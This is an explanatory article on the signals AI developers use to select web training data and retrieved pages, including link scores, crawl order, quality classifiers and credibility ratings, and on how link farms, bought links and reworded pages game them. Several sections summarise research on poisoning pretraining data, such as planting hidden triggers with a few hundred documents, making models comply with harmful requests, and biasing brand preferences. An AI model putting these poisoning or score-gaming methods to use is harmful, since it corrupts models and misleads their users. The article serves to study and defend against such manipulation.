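# Manipulating the web signals that AI developers use to choose training data and sources

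## How web pages are scored before AI systems use them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, most of which comes from the public web. A modern training set holds trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than any staff could read, so developers use software to measure each page or site and to keep, drop or repeat pages according to the results. A reliability signal is any measurable feature that developers treat as a sign that a page is worth using, such as the links it receives from other sites, its domain's reputation, people's votes on it, or the score a classifier gives its text.

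A page can also reach a chatbot through retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages when a user asks a question and uses them to answer. Signals influence which pages it fetches, though these are not always the signals used to choose training data. Manipulating either process means raising a page's signals without improving the page.

### From publication to training set

Before a web page can enter a training set, a crawler, a program that moves through the web by following links, has to find the page's address and download it. A crawler can fetch only a limited number of pages, so it has to choose among them. Many openly documented training sets take much of their text from the public web archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that runs its own crawler. According to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, this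 crawler picks its targets mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few link steps separate a site from all the others.

If the crawler fetches the article, an extraction tool turns the HTML into plain text and removes menus, footers and adverts. Extraction is the first step in the curation pipeline, the chain of programs that turns crawled pages into a training set, and it already filters their content. The AI company Reflection describes the data behind its first downloadable model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It wrote its own extraction program because it found that open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and code.

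*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the fullest public count of how many web documents remain after filtering and deduplication. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites. Other rules removed documents that were too short or too long, heavy with symbols, internally repetitive or full of stock spam phrases. A language classifier then kept only English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Next, the team removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the pool, and near copies, keeping the most recently crawled version. Finally, it removed long passages that recurred across documents, which left about 9.7 billion documents.

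The team scored pages for quality only at this point. A quality classifier is a small model that gives each document a number for its predicted usefulness in training. The Olmo team built theirs using collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, along with ELI5, a set of questions with plain-language answers, as good examples and a sample of general web text as bad ones. The rose article scores well if its wording resembles the good examples. The team sorted the pool into 24 topics and each topic into twenty tiers by score, then discarded low tiers and repeated high ones. One curve in the report shows the bottom 40% of the data dropped and the top 5% used seven times, which gives the highest-scoring pages more weight in training. The final training data drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start.

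Other developers arrange the same steps slightly differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact duplicates early, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applied a blacklist of sites, which removed a further 5.5%. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes extraction, rules and deduplication, followed by scoring with two fine-tuned language models; its developers kept only documents whose combined scores put them in the high-quality class. *FLUX* (2026) calls the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines "largely homogeneous". An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about one developer's rules by studying another's.

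Retrieval is separate from training-data filtering. A search service keeps its own index of the web, ranks the indexed pages for each query, and sends the top few to the model. The rose article can be in that index even if it never passed a training filter, and a page may pass a training filter but not rank in search.

### Links, domains, votes and text

Published training pipelines score web pages almost entirely on their text. Ostendorff, who reviewed these pipelines in October 2026, names two exceptions: blocklists that exclude certain categories of domain, and starting lists of links that people had shared on social platforms. The appendix of the *Beam* report shows the same pattern. It lists about forty signals that Reflection computed for its web documents, from the share of words in capitals to the probability that a page contains real mathematics. Only one of them, a blocklist category,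 concerns the domain rather than the text.

Links matter earlier, when a crawler chooses which pages to fetch. Common Crawl publishes a web graph, a map of the links between sites, and gives each site two scores. One is harmonic centrality and the other is PageRank, which rises when high-scoring sites link to the site. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), a post on Common Crawl's blog, confirms that these scores help the crawler choose which pages to fetch. The scores are a weak guide to quality. In Ostendorff's simulations, a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the pages and chose sites by harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many pages that the classifier scored highly as one that chose at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler with perfect knowledge of each site would have collected four to eight times as many.

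Researchers have also tried using links to filter pages that a crawler had already collected. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) got no improvement from a PageRank-type score, but an equal mix of pages from central and peripheral sites raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average score on 23 tasks from 39.8% to 41.4%. None of the developers' pipelines described above uses this method.

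Domain reputation enters training mostly as a yes-or-no matter, through the blocklists. Finer versions exist in neighbouring trades. *Pre-Crawl Prioritization and Seed Classification for Large-Scale Web Archiving* describes a system for choosing what to archive, and the 2026 paper gives each domain a running score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × average score of the latest batch of addresses

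Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a domain's history loses influence. When α is small, a domain with a good history keeps most of its standing for a while after its pages get worse. Scoring whole sites would make some sense for training too, because Ostendorff found that, across ten classifiers, differences between sites accounted for 43 to 62% of the variation in page scores, and differences between pages on the same site accounted for the rest.

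When Reflection found identical code files in several repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it preferred the copy from the repository with more stars and forks (bookmarks and copies made by other users). These votes affected which repository represented the file but not the text itself, since the copies were identical. Votes have more influence in lists of socially shared links, where they can determine whether a page is included at all.

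The description above covers only developers who publish their methods. Companies with leading closed models disclose little about which pages they train on or how they score them, and their pipelines may differ from the open ones in ways outsiders cannot check. Even Reflection, which released its model for anyone to download, got some of its web data from unnamed third-party providers and uses its own quality classifier.

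### Why a score can be gamed

A page's score is a proxy for how useful the page will be to a model. Measuring that usefulness directly would require training the model twice, with and without the page, so developers choose a feature that correlated with usefulness when they checked. Ostendorff explains that "quality" in this literature means a classifier's prediction of usefulness, which stands in for performance on benchmarks, and that neither is the intrinsic quality of the document.

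The scores used as proxies for page quality can be wrong even when nobody is manipulating them. DCLM, an open project on training data, trained a widely used classifier on English examples. Ostendorff found that it gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, presumably not because the non-English sites were better. Reflection found that a standard set of rules would have deleted 80 to 88% of the tokens in the mathematical, scientific and programming pages that it chose to keep. It also tested DCLM's classifier and another popular one, FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of pages that its staff had picked by hand to be difficult. The classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures exaggerate the ordinary error rate, because the pages were unusually hard and Reflection was making the case for its own classifier. They do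 show that the classifiers make errors, which attackers try to find and cause more of.

In a hypothetical example, a developer chooses from ten web pages, five useful and five not, and keeps every page that scores at least 0.50.

| Page | Useful? | Score at first | Score after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| B | yes | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C | yes | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| D | yes | 0.62 | 0.62 |
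| E | yes | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| F | no | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| G | no | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| H | no | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| I | no | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| J | no | 0.12 | 0.12 |

At first the developer keeps A, B, C, D and F. Four of these five pages are useful, compared with half of the original ten, so the score helps even though it keeps one page that isn't useful and drops one that is. Then the owners of G, H and I reword their pages until their scores rise, without improving anything else. With the same threshold, the developer now keeps eight pages, of which four are useful, the same proportion expected from choosing pages at random.

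The developer can raise the threshold to 0.75, which excludes every useless page but also excludes D. The developer can instead keep a fixed number of pages, such as the top five, in which case H and G are included and D drops out even though its text hasn't changed. *Olmo 3* sorts pages by percentile within each topic, so, as with a fixed number, one page's rise pushes another down.

### Who wants to move the scores

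Marketers are quite open about wanting chatbots to recommend their products. Burns reports that consultants in search engine optimisation (SEO, getting pages to rank higher) compare their clients' link scores with competitors', track changes over time, and judge possible link sources by their place in the web graph. One consultant has built a free tool that covers about 18 million domains. Marketers control their own sites, can pay for links, and can check the result by asking a chatbot the questions customers ask.

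Propagandists want a claim or narrative repeated. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who uses the model to reach its users. The paper studies poisoning, which means placing content in training data to change how the trained model behaves. A propagandist needs volume more than a marketer does, and cares little about whose site carries the text.

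A saboteur targets the model itself. Graf and colleagues give the examples of making a model comply with harmful requests and making it answer certain phrases with nonsense, so that users get no help on those topics. This can take little text, since earlier work they cite planted a hidden trigger with 250 documents.

None of these people needs inside access. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' study uses the web as any reader or publisher would, and cannot see the training code, the data or the model's weights, or know in advance which pages a crawler will take. But such an attacker can run a draft through published filters before posting it, and can look up which pages of a site Common Crawl has captured. With a closed model, outsiders can see the crawl and the chatbot's answers but almost nothing in between. A marketer trying to influence live answers can learn by trial and error within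 days, while a saboteur who wants to change a model through its training data has to wait for the next model.

Outsiders can rewrite their own pages, add links, open accounts to vote or comment, and sometimes buy a domain with a good reputation. They can't change the developer's thresholds or blocklists.

### Crawled, kept, learned, cited

An attacker can succeed at one stage and fail at the next, and claims about manipulation often run the stages together. Getting into the crawl is the easiest to confirm and means the least, given that about one document in eighty survived the Olmo pipeline. Graf and colleagues write the chance that a planted text reaches the training set as a product:

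P(included) = P(the attacker can place the text on a page) × P(the text survives crawling and extraction, once placed) × P(the page passes the filters, once extracted)

Because the terms are multiplied, an attempt fails if any one of them is near zero. Online adverts are an example. An advertiser can put words on many other people's pages, but the extracted plain text doesn't include the advert's content, so the middle term is close to zero.

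A text can also pass every filter and leave little trace in the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data that included a preference for one company over a rival (one pair was Boeing and Airbus), then measured which name the models gave a higher probability in new sentences. The models learned the preference. They were then given instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. Commercial models are hundreds of times larger still, so the trend is encouraging for defenders, but these results can't be used to estimate how much of the effect those models would keep.

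An AI system can cite a page in a live answer even if the page had none of the earlier successes. Burns's best figures are preliminary and come from a marketer, Brie Moreau. In them, a page ranked first on Google had a 46 to 48% chance of being cited by an AI system, and a page ranked tenth had about a 19 to 20% chance. Even if these figures are accurate, they are correlations, and a page's quality may well explain both its rank and its citation.

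Burns also sets out the argument that higher centrality leads to more frequent crawling, which leads to more appearances in the archive and therefore more weight in training. The last step is doubtful because deduplication exists partly to remove repeated captures of the same page, and in the Olmo pipeline it did so before any scoring began. More crawling could still bring in more distinct pages from a favoured site, and that advantage would survive deduplication. Burns does not measure how large the advantage is or whether it changes what a model writes.

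## Link farms, bought links and the order in which pages are crawled

Common Crawl's two link scores, PageRank and harmonic centrality, both depend on links from elsewhere, so a site's owner can't get a better place in the crawl just by editing its own pages. The owner has to get more links, either by building a link farm, which is a set of pages or sites that exist mainly to link to a target, or by paying for a link on an established site. These tactics affect the two scores quite differently.

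### PageRank under attack

The idea behind PageRank is a reader who clicks links at random and now and then jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time that this reader spends on it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, set out the calculation for the whole web at once. For a single page x, it comes to

PageRank(x) = c × [sum of PageRank(y) ÷ links(y)] + (1 − c) ÷ N

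The sum covers every page y that links to x, links(y) is the number of links on y, and N is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor c, usually 0.85, is the chance that the reader follows a link rather than jumping. Each page divides its score among the pages it links to, and every page also gets (1 − c) ÷ N regardless of which pages link to it. As long as every page links somewhere, the average score is 1 ÷ N.

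A link farm collects those allowances. Suppose a spammer makes k pages that link only to one target, and the target links back to all of them. Write P for the target's score. Between them, the farm pages receive cP from the target plus k allowances, and they send a fraction c of that total back:

P = c × [cP + k(1 − c) ÷ N] + (1 − c) ÷ N

Solving for P gives

P = (ck + 1) ÷ ((1 + c)N)

With k = 1,000 and c = 0.85, the target scores 851 ÷ 1.85, or about 460 times the average, with no links from outside the farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that no other way of connecting the same pages gives the target a higher score. Much of that score comes from the target's links back to the farm. If the target had no outgoing links, the same 1,000 pages would give it only about 128 times the average.

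The farm concentrates PageRank on the target without creating any. Its 1,001 pages have the combined score of 1,001 average pages, with the target holding 460 times the average and each farm page about half the average. Doubling the target's score therefore takes roughly twice as many pages. Two spammers with 1,000 farm pages each can raise both their targets to 851 times the average by having the targets link only to each other, because the targets then pass no score back to the farm pages. Farm pages enter the calculation only if the crawler finds them.

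Links from outside the farm add an extra term to the formula. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call them hijacked links, referring to spam posted in web directories and on unmoderated bulletin boards, but a bought link has the same effect. If outside links bring the target a total of λ, its score rises by cλ ÷ (1 − c²). For example, a link from a page that scores 10,000 times the average and has 100 outgoing links raises the target's score by about 306 times the average, as much as 667 extra farm pages would. If that page had 10,000 outgoing links, the link would raise the score by less than seven farm pages would. A seller who puts many buyers' links on one page therefore reduces how much each link raises its buyer's score.

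### Harmonic centrality under attack

Harmonic centrality ignores how many links a page has and looks only at distance:

H(x) = sum of 1 ÷ d(y, x)

The sum covers every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site with a direct link to x adds 1, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no route to x adds nothing. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, present the measure as a correction to closeness, an older score based on distance. In their account, the correction deals naturally with unreachable sites. They tested many centrality measures for a few basic properties that such a measure should have, and only harmonic centrality had them all.

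Two posts on Common Crawl's blog describe the score with the links running in opposite directions. *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) describes it as how reachable a site is from all the others. Burns, writing two months earlier, describes it as how easily a site can reach other sites. If Burns's version were right, anyone could raise their score by linking to many other sites.

A link farm does little to raise this score. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million sites are each four links away from a target, which gives it a score of 25 million. If a spammer registers 10,000 sites that link straight to the target, each adds 1, so the score rises by 10,000, or 0.04%. Suppose instead that one link from a hub, a site that a great many others link to, shortens every route to the target from four links to three. The score then rises by 100 million × (1/3 − 1/4), or about 8.3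 million, which is a third of the original score and would take a farm of 8.3 million sites to match.

A real hub can shorten almost every route, but not all of them. In *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018) counted how many domains lay at each distance from Google and from an obscure site called hotsiteskey.info. In ClueWeb09, a crawl of a billion pages from early 2009, the obscure site had only one incoming link, from the free blogging service blogspot.com.

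| Links away | Domains at that distance from google.com | Domains at that distance from hotsiteskey.info |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 2 | 6.1 million | 650,000 |
| 3 | 1.7 million | 5.8 million |
| 4 | 214,000 | 2.3 million |
| 5 | 23,100 | 285,000 |

Applying the harmonic formula to these counts gives Google a score of about 4.7 million and hotsiteskey.info about 2.9 million, or 62% of Google's. PageRank would have split Blogspot's score among all the sites its bloggers linked to, but harmonic centrality gives a link from a hub the same value whether the hub has ten outgoing links or a million.

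A site with a high score can still rank low. All the other sites that Blogspot authors linked to got the same short routes, so many scores are close together, and a site with 62% of Google's score could rank below millions of others. When Cui and colleagues ranked domains by how many other domains were exactly two links away, hotsiteskey.info came 2,951,371st. If a crawler sets its budget by rank, one hub link will move an obscure site past sites without such a link, but probably not into the small group crawled most heavily.

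### Spam in Common Crawl's graph

A link farm costs more to build when the graph counts domains than when it counts hosts. A domain is a name, such as example.com, that somebody has to pay to register. A host is any full name under it, such as shop.example.com, and the domain's owner can create as many as they like for free.

Spammers did this on a large scale. Nagel (2017), in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017*, reported that the host graph from three of that year's crawls contained 5.1 billion hosts, possibly half or more of which belonged to clusters of link spam. Common Crawl had identified 300,000 spam domains containing 2.25 billion hosts, an average of 7,500 for each domain that someone had paid for.

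Very little of this reached the archive. Pages from the identified spam domains made up under 2% of the October 2017 crawl (56 million of 3.6 billion), and the crawler had visited only 70,000 of the 300,000 domains. Part of the gap arises because Common Crawl's graph includes any host that a crawled page links to, even if the crawler never went there. Nagel doesn't say how much of the rest was due to the crawler's priorities. Common Crawl announced that it would start penalising pages from these domains.

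The 2% covers only the spam that Common Crawl had recognised, so it leaves out any farm that passed for a group of ordinary sites. Common Crawl has since marked the post as obsolete, so the figures show what spammers were doing in 2017 and can't be used to estimate today's share.

The domain graph is harder to flood because every node costs money. But Nagel explains that Common Crawl combines all the blogs on blogspot.com into a single domain. In that graph, a link from a new blog counts as a link from the whole service.

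By January 2026, marketers were tracking these scores in the hope of increasing their presence in training data. Burns tells them that a single link from a site deep in the web's core could do more than dozens from isolated sites, which agrees with the arithmetic above. To explain the interest, he cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report, which found that 64% of 47 language models had used a filtered version of Common Crawl and that over 80% of GPT-3's training tokens came from it. Burns works for Common Crawl and also in search marketing at the software company Intuit, so he has some reason to find the score important. In March, Common Crawl added a public tool that charts both scores over time for any of the top 1,000 domains. Owners of other sites can use the consultant's free tool that Burns describes. With either tool, site owners can see whether new links have changed a score, but not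 whether the score has affected a model.

### What a better place in the crawl is worth

Ostendorff's experiments are the best available test of whether crawl order has much influence on what developers keep. He extracted the text from 224 archive files, about a quarter of one percent of the February and March 2024 crawl, and scored three million pages from 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers. The simulations described earlier used these scores. In them, crawling by harmonic centrality did little better than a random order, sometimes did worse, and fell far short of a crawler with perfect knowledge of each host.

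Ordering by centrality did worse than random order when DCLM's classifier did the scoring, partly because of language. The classifier favours non-English hosts, and centrality also varies with language. The correlation between centrality and DCLM scores is tiny both across all hosts (−0.083) and among English hosts alone (+0.064). Central hosts also contain a mix of good and bad pages, and crawling them first roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) in the result.

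For 5.65 million hosts, Ostendorff then compared the share of known pages that Common Crawl had downloaded with the share of downloaded pages that passed a quality filter. The correlation was −0.08. Typically, about 20% of downloaded pages passed the filter on the least-crawled hosts, and about 4% on those crawled almost completely. He estimates that the crawler skipped 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses it knew, assuming that the pages it skipped on each host are as good as the ones it downloaded. News publishers and scholarly repositories are prominent among the affected sites, and .uk sites account for 23% of the missing high-quality pages.

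Common Crawl had already fetched nearly every page it knew of on most of these hosts, so a small site in that position has little to gain from buying links to move up the order. A large site that the crawler has only partly covered could gain more, and so could a new one whose pages the crawler hasn't discovered. This is an inference from the coverage figures, since Ostendorff did not test the effect of adding links to a site. He did find that the rankings are stable, with hosts' positions in one release of the graph correlating at 0.85 or higher with their positions up to 15 months later. A link that stays online might therefore keep its value for a year or more, although a site that suddenly jumped up such a stable ranking would also be easy to notice.

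Ostendorff counted high-scoring pages but did not train any models. Yu, Liu and Xiong trained models for *Craw4LLM* (2025), which simulated crawls over a collection of 900 million pages. Ostendorff reports that crawling pages in order of how many links they received produced models that reached 69.5% of the performance of an ideal selection, compared with 78.1% for random crawling and 95.3% for crawling by a text classifier's scores. Badoni and colleagues report that the classifier-led crawler matched its baseline while fetching 21% as many pages. If a developer adopted such a crawler, buying links would be much less useful, and an attacker would do better to manipulate the text of pages.

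Links have not done much better as a filter on pages already collected. The DCLM project divided its documents into five groups by PageRank, and no group beat a random sample. Ostendorff suggests a possible reason: PageRank and quality rise together among hosts that share a top-level domain, but pooling all the domains can hide this.

Badoni and colleagues' method, WebGraphMix, is the exception, and it doesn't reward popularity in the ordinary sense. It uses betweenness, which measures how often a site lies on the shortest routes between other sites:

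B(v) = sum over all pairs s, t of (shortest routes from s to t through v) ÷ (all shortest routes from s to t)

Facebook and Google are at the top of this ranking, and sites such as a personal writing blog and a small dance-film company's website are at the bottom. The best mixture took half its text from central sites, at the top, and half from peripheral sites, at the bottom. Training on central sites alone slightly lowered scores on science and factual knowledge, from 34.2% to 33.9%, while training on peripheral sites alone raised them to 35.4%. Adding DCLM's quality scores to the mixture brought the overall average to 43.8%, compared with 42.3% for the quality scores alone. With a smaller model of about 400 million parameters, the mixture of central and peripheral sites scored only 0.1 points higher than random selection.

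If a developer used WebGraphMix, half of the training text would come from sites ranked near the bottom of the link graph. A spammer can create such a site by registering a domain and getting just enough links for it to appear in the graph. Buying more links could hurt the site's chances of being included by moving it into the middle of the ranking, which the mixture skips. Badoni and colleagues did not test their method against manipulation.

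### Sampling three pages from each host

Ostendorff proposes using the quality of a few sample pages, rather than links, to decide how deeply to crawl a site. The crawler first fetches three pages from every host and runs a quality classifier on them. It then uses the rest of its crawl budget to fully crawl the hosts whose samples scored best. This works because pages on the same host tend to have similar scores. The share of good pages in a three-page sample correlated at 0.53 with the share among the host's remaining pages. Sampling five pages raised the correlation to 0.57, and sampling more than 15 or 20 added almost nothing.

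In simulations, the method found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth, and came close to the crawler with perfect knowledge. The advantage was largest when the budget was small and fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew. Crawling the most central hosts deeply barely improved on the shallow crawl. The simulations used pages that Common Crawl had already collected. Ostendorff warns that three pages may not be enough for other hosts, and that a live crawler would also have to discover new addresses, and links may still help with that.

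He does not consider site owners who prepare for the sample, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A link score depends on what many other people do, whereas the owner writes every page in a three-page sample. If the crawler always began with the home page and the first pages linked from it, an owner could write three good pages and fill the rest of the site with anything. Random sampling makes this much harder. If a tenth of a site's pages are good, three randomly chosen pages will all be good one time in a thousand. For an even chance, about 79% of the pages would have to be good.

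A crawler that samples a site before crawling it deeply can pick only from addresses it already knows, so an owner could publish a few good pages, wait for the sample, and then add thousands of poor ones. The crawler could counter this by continuing to score pages during the deep crawl and stopping when they fall well below the sample. Even if it didn't, the developer's filters would score each page separately before training. The owner would mostly gain more of the crawler's time, along with a place in the archive for any page that can pass those filters by itself.

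### Starting from sites that people have checked

Search engines faced link farms long before AI developers did, and one of the best-known responses was to stop giving every page the same baseline score. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) start from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. If experts identify a small number of good sites by hand, the sites linked from these are probably good too, and so, with less certainty, are the sites one step further on.

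TrustRank reduces trust along the way for two reasons. Every extra step adds another chance that someone linked to a bad page, so trust shrinks by a fixed fraction at each link. People who put hundreds of links on a page also tend to take less care over each one, so a page's trust divides equally among its links. The resulting formula is PageRank with one change:

Trust(x) = α × [sum of Trust(y) ÷ links(y)] + (1 − α) × s(x)

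The number α has the same function as c. The sites that the experts approved split the starting share s(x) equally and every other site gets zero, so a farm page no longer receives any score just for existing.

A made-up web of five sites shows the steps. Library links to Museum and Forum, Museum links to Forum, and Forum links back to Library. Pills is a spam site and Farm is its link farm, and the two link only to each other. An expert has checked and approved Library, and α is 0.85.

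1. All the trust starts at Library, which has 1. The other four sites have 0.
2. In the first round, Library sends out 85% of its trust in two equal parts, so Museum and Forum get 0.425 each. Library gets its starting share of 0.15.
3. In the second round, Museum sends 0.361 to Forum, and Forum sends 0.361 to Library. Library sends 0.064 each to Museum and Forum and again receives 0.15. Library now has 0.511, Museum 0.064 and Forum 0.425.
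4. Further rounds change the numbers less and less, until they settle at 0.45, 0.19 and 0.36. Pills and Farm still have nothing, because no route leads to them from Library.

Then a spammer posts a link to Pills in a discussion on Forum. The table gives the settled scores before and after.

| Site | PageRank before | TrustRank before | PageRank after | TrustRank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
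| Museum | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Forum | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Pills | 0.20 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Farm | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Before the spammer's post, PageRank ranks Pills above Museum even though no honest site links to Pills, while TrustRank gives Pills zero trust. After the post, Pills has more trust than the site the expert checked, because Pills and Farm link only to each other and the trust that enters through Forum circulates between them. The example exaggerates the damage, since Forum has only two outgoing links and a real forum might have thousands. But it does show how a spammer can get around TrustRank, by buying or posting a link from a trusted site to a farm that would otherwise be useless.

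Gyöngyi and colleagues note that spammers can get links from good sites by posting on unmoderated message boards or by setting up "honey pots". These offer something useful, such as copies of software documentation, to attract honest links, then pass the benefit to spam through hidden links. The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista, examined more than 2,000 of them by hand, and concluded that fewer than 200 good starting sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web.

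### Which ranking keeps spam out of the crawl

A crawler has an easier task than a search engine because it doesn't need to identify every spam site. It can visit obscure sites at a low default rate of a few pages a day, which does little harm if some of them are spam. The serious mistake is to give a spam domain one of the very large crawl budgets meant for the highest-ranked domains. Cui and colleagues estimate that the top 1,000 domains in one ranking supplied 18% of Google's index in 2008, about 30,000 times as many pages per domain as the rest.

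In *Agnostic Topology-Based Spam Avoidance in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, Sparkman, Lee and Loguinov ranked 89 million domains in four ways, using a 2007 crawl of 6.3 billion pages. They then opened the top 1,000 domains from each list in a browser and counted the spam.

| How the domains were ranked | Spam domains in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 49 |
| Incoming links, each weighted by how few links the linking domain has | 39 |
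| Number of domains that link in | 9 |
| Number of domains exactly two links away | 1 |

PageRank placed a spam domain fourth on the entire web. Sparkman and colleagues attribute PageRank's poor performance to the way it divides a domain's score among the sites it links to. A domain with many outgoing links contributes very little to each site, so sites that are popular with such domains get less credit than they should, and spam can catch up with them. Counting the domains that link to each site worked better and took far less computation.

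Counting domains two links away did best because it defeats link exchanges, in which every member links to every other. In an exchange with 1,000 members, each has 999 incoming links, but no member is two links away from another, so the exchange adds nothing to the two-link count. The researchers found a real case in worldnews.com, a news business that had spread its content over hundreds of domains that all linked to one another. These domains appeared in large numbers from about position 4,000 in the list based on incoming links, but none reached the top 10,000 of the two-link list. Cui and colleagues estimate that a link farm would need millions of paid domains, rather than thousands, to compete on the two-link count.

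The 2018 paper repeated the comparison on ClueWeb09, where the two-link count ranked two spam domains in the top 1,000. It also added TrustRank, which did better than PageRank in most tests, about as well as counting incoming links, and worse than the two-link count in almost every test. The 2004 version of TrustRank started from sites chosen by experts. Cui and colleagues wanted a method that needed no human checking, so they used automatic lists instead, and the best of these contained only google.com. TrustRank might have done better with carefully checked starting sites. Researchers have since gone further in combining links with human judgements, for example by training graph neural networks to predict a site's credibility.

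An exact two-link count took almost three days of computing on the 2007 crawl. Cui and colleagues developed an estimate that runs 36,000 times faster, with an average error below 1% for the top domains. They had less success with longer distances. The obscure hotsiteskey.info had 5.8 million domains three links away and Google had 1.7 million, so ranking by that count would have put hotsiteskey.info above Google. Harmonic centrality, which their comparison leaves out, gives each of those domains a third of the weight of a direct link.

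## Credibility scores for whole websites

A domain credibility score rates how reliable a whole website is, whereas a link score measures the site's position in the web graph, regardless of whether its pages are accurate. Credibility scores start with experts, who have examined and rated roughly ten thousand news sites out of tens of millions of domains. Researchers train models to predict scores for the rest, so a site owner can try to influence either the raters or the evidence that the models use.

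### Merging six sets of ratings

*Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains how two organisations produce many of the ratings that researchers use. The company NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating website, grades factual reporting on a ten-point scale, where 7 or more is bad.

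*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared these two with four other sources. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 domains and Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216. A list by Jana Lasser and colleagues covered 4,767, the Iffy index of unreliable sources 1,388, Ad Fontes Media 283 and a group of professional fact-checkers 60. The correlations between pairs of sources ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters broadly agreed on which sites were better. They agreed less on how good the sites were. With all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the fact-checkers' domains scored below 0.60, compared with 29% of Ad Fontes Media's, partly because the two had rated different sites.

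To merge the sets, Lin and colleagues first estimated each missing rating from the ratings that did exist. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of ratings that captures as much as possible of the variation between sites:

score(site) = w₁ × rating₁(site) + w₂ × rating₂(site) + …

The result, rescaled from 0 to 1, covers 11,520 domains and accounts for 68% of the variation. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company does not allow others to publish aggregates that include them. Lin and colleagues found very similar results when they included the ratings.

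| Site | Merged score | Media Bias/Fact Check | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Common Dreams | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Before It's News | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Merging lists reduces the effect of one rater's peculiarities, as with Common Dreams, but a site in the middle can still pass on one list and fail on another. NewsGuard gave Fox News 57 out of 100, below its own threshold. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (Williams, Carragher and Carley, 2024) counted the bottom 40% of the merged list as unreliable. This put the threshold at 0.5162, and Fox News scored just above it.

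Many of the merged scores also depend on very few human ratings. The five sources other than NewsGuard together rated at most 9,714 of the 11,520 domains, so NewsGuard alone rated at least 1,806. When only one organisation has rated a site, the other entries are estimates, and an owner who wants a better score probably has to persuade one organisation instead of six. Being missing from a list can also help a bad site. The Iffy index lists only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from it the top score of 1. Whatdoesitmean.com got this score even though the fact-checkers had given it 0.

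### Predicting the scores of unrated sites

In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the merged scores to the wider web. They built monthly graphs from Common Crawl's data, and the one for December 2024 has 45 million domains and about a billion links. They removed domains with fewer than three links, kept up to six documents for each remaining domain, and used a language model to turn the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They trained their models on 60% of the domains that Lin and colleagues had scored, tuned them on 20% and tested them on the remaining 20%.

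Some of these models are graph neural networks, which predict a site's score from the sites around it as well as from the site itself. Each site starts with a list of numbers, such as its embedding, and the network then updates every list:

new numbers(v) = σ(W × [sum of a(v, u) × numbers(u)])

The sum covers site v and each site u that shares a link with it. The weight a(v, u) sets how much u counts. W is a table of values that the network learns in training, and σ is a simple function, for example replacing negative results with zero. In a basic network, a(v, u) depends only on how many links the two sites have. CrediBench's best link-only model was a graph attention network, which also learns a(v, u). After one update, a site's numbers reflect its direct neighbours, and after three they reflect sites up to three links away. A final step turns the numbers into a score.

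The table shows how far the predictions for December 2024 were from the experts' scores, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model used | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it always predicted the average score) | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| Site's name, with a language model | 0.162 | 0.765 |
| Name and web search, with a language model | 0.158 | 0.719 |
| Links | 0.128 | 0.763 |
| Text | 0.118 | 0.506 |
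| Text and links | 0.111 | 0.611 |
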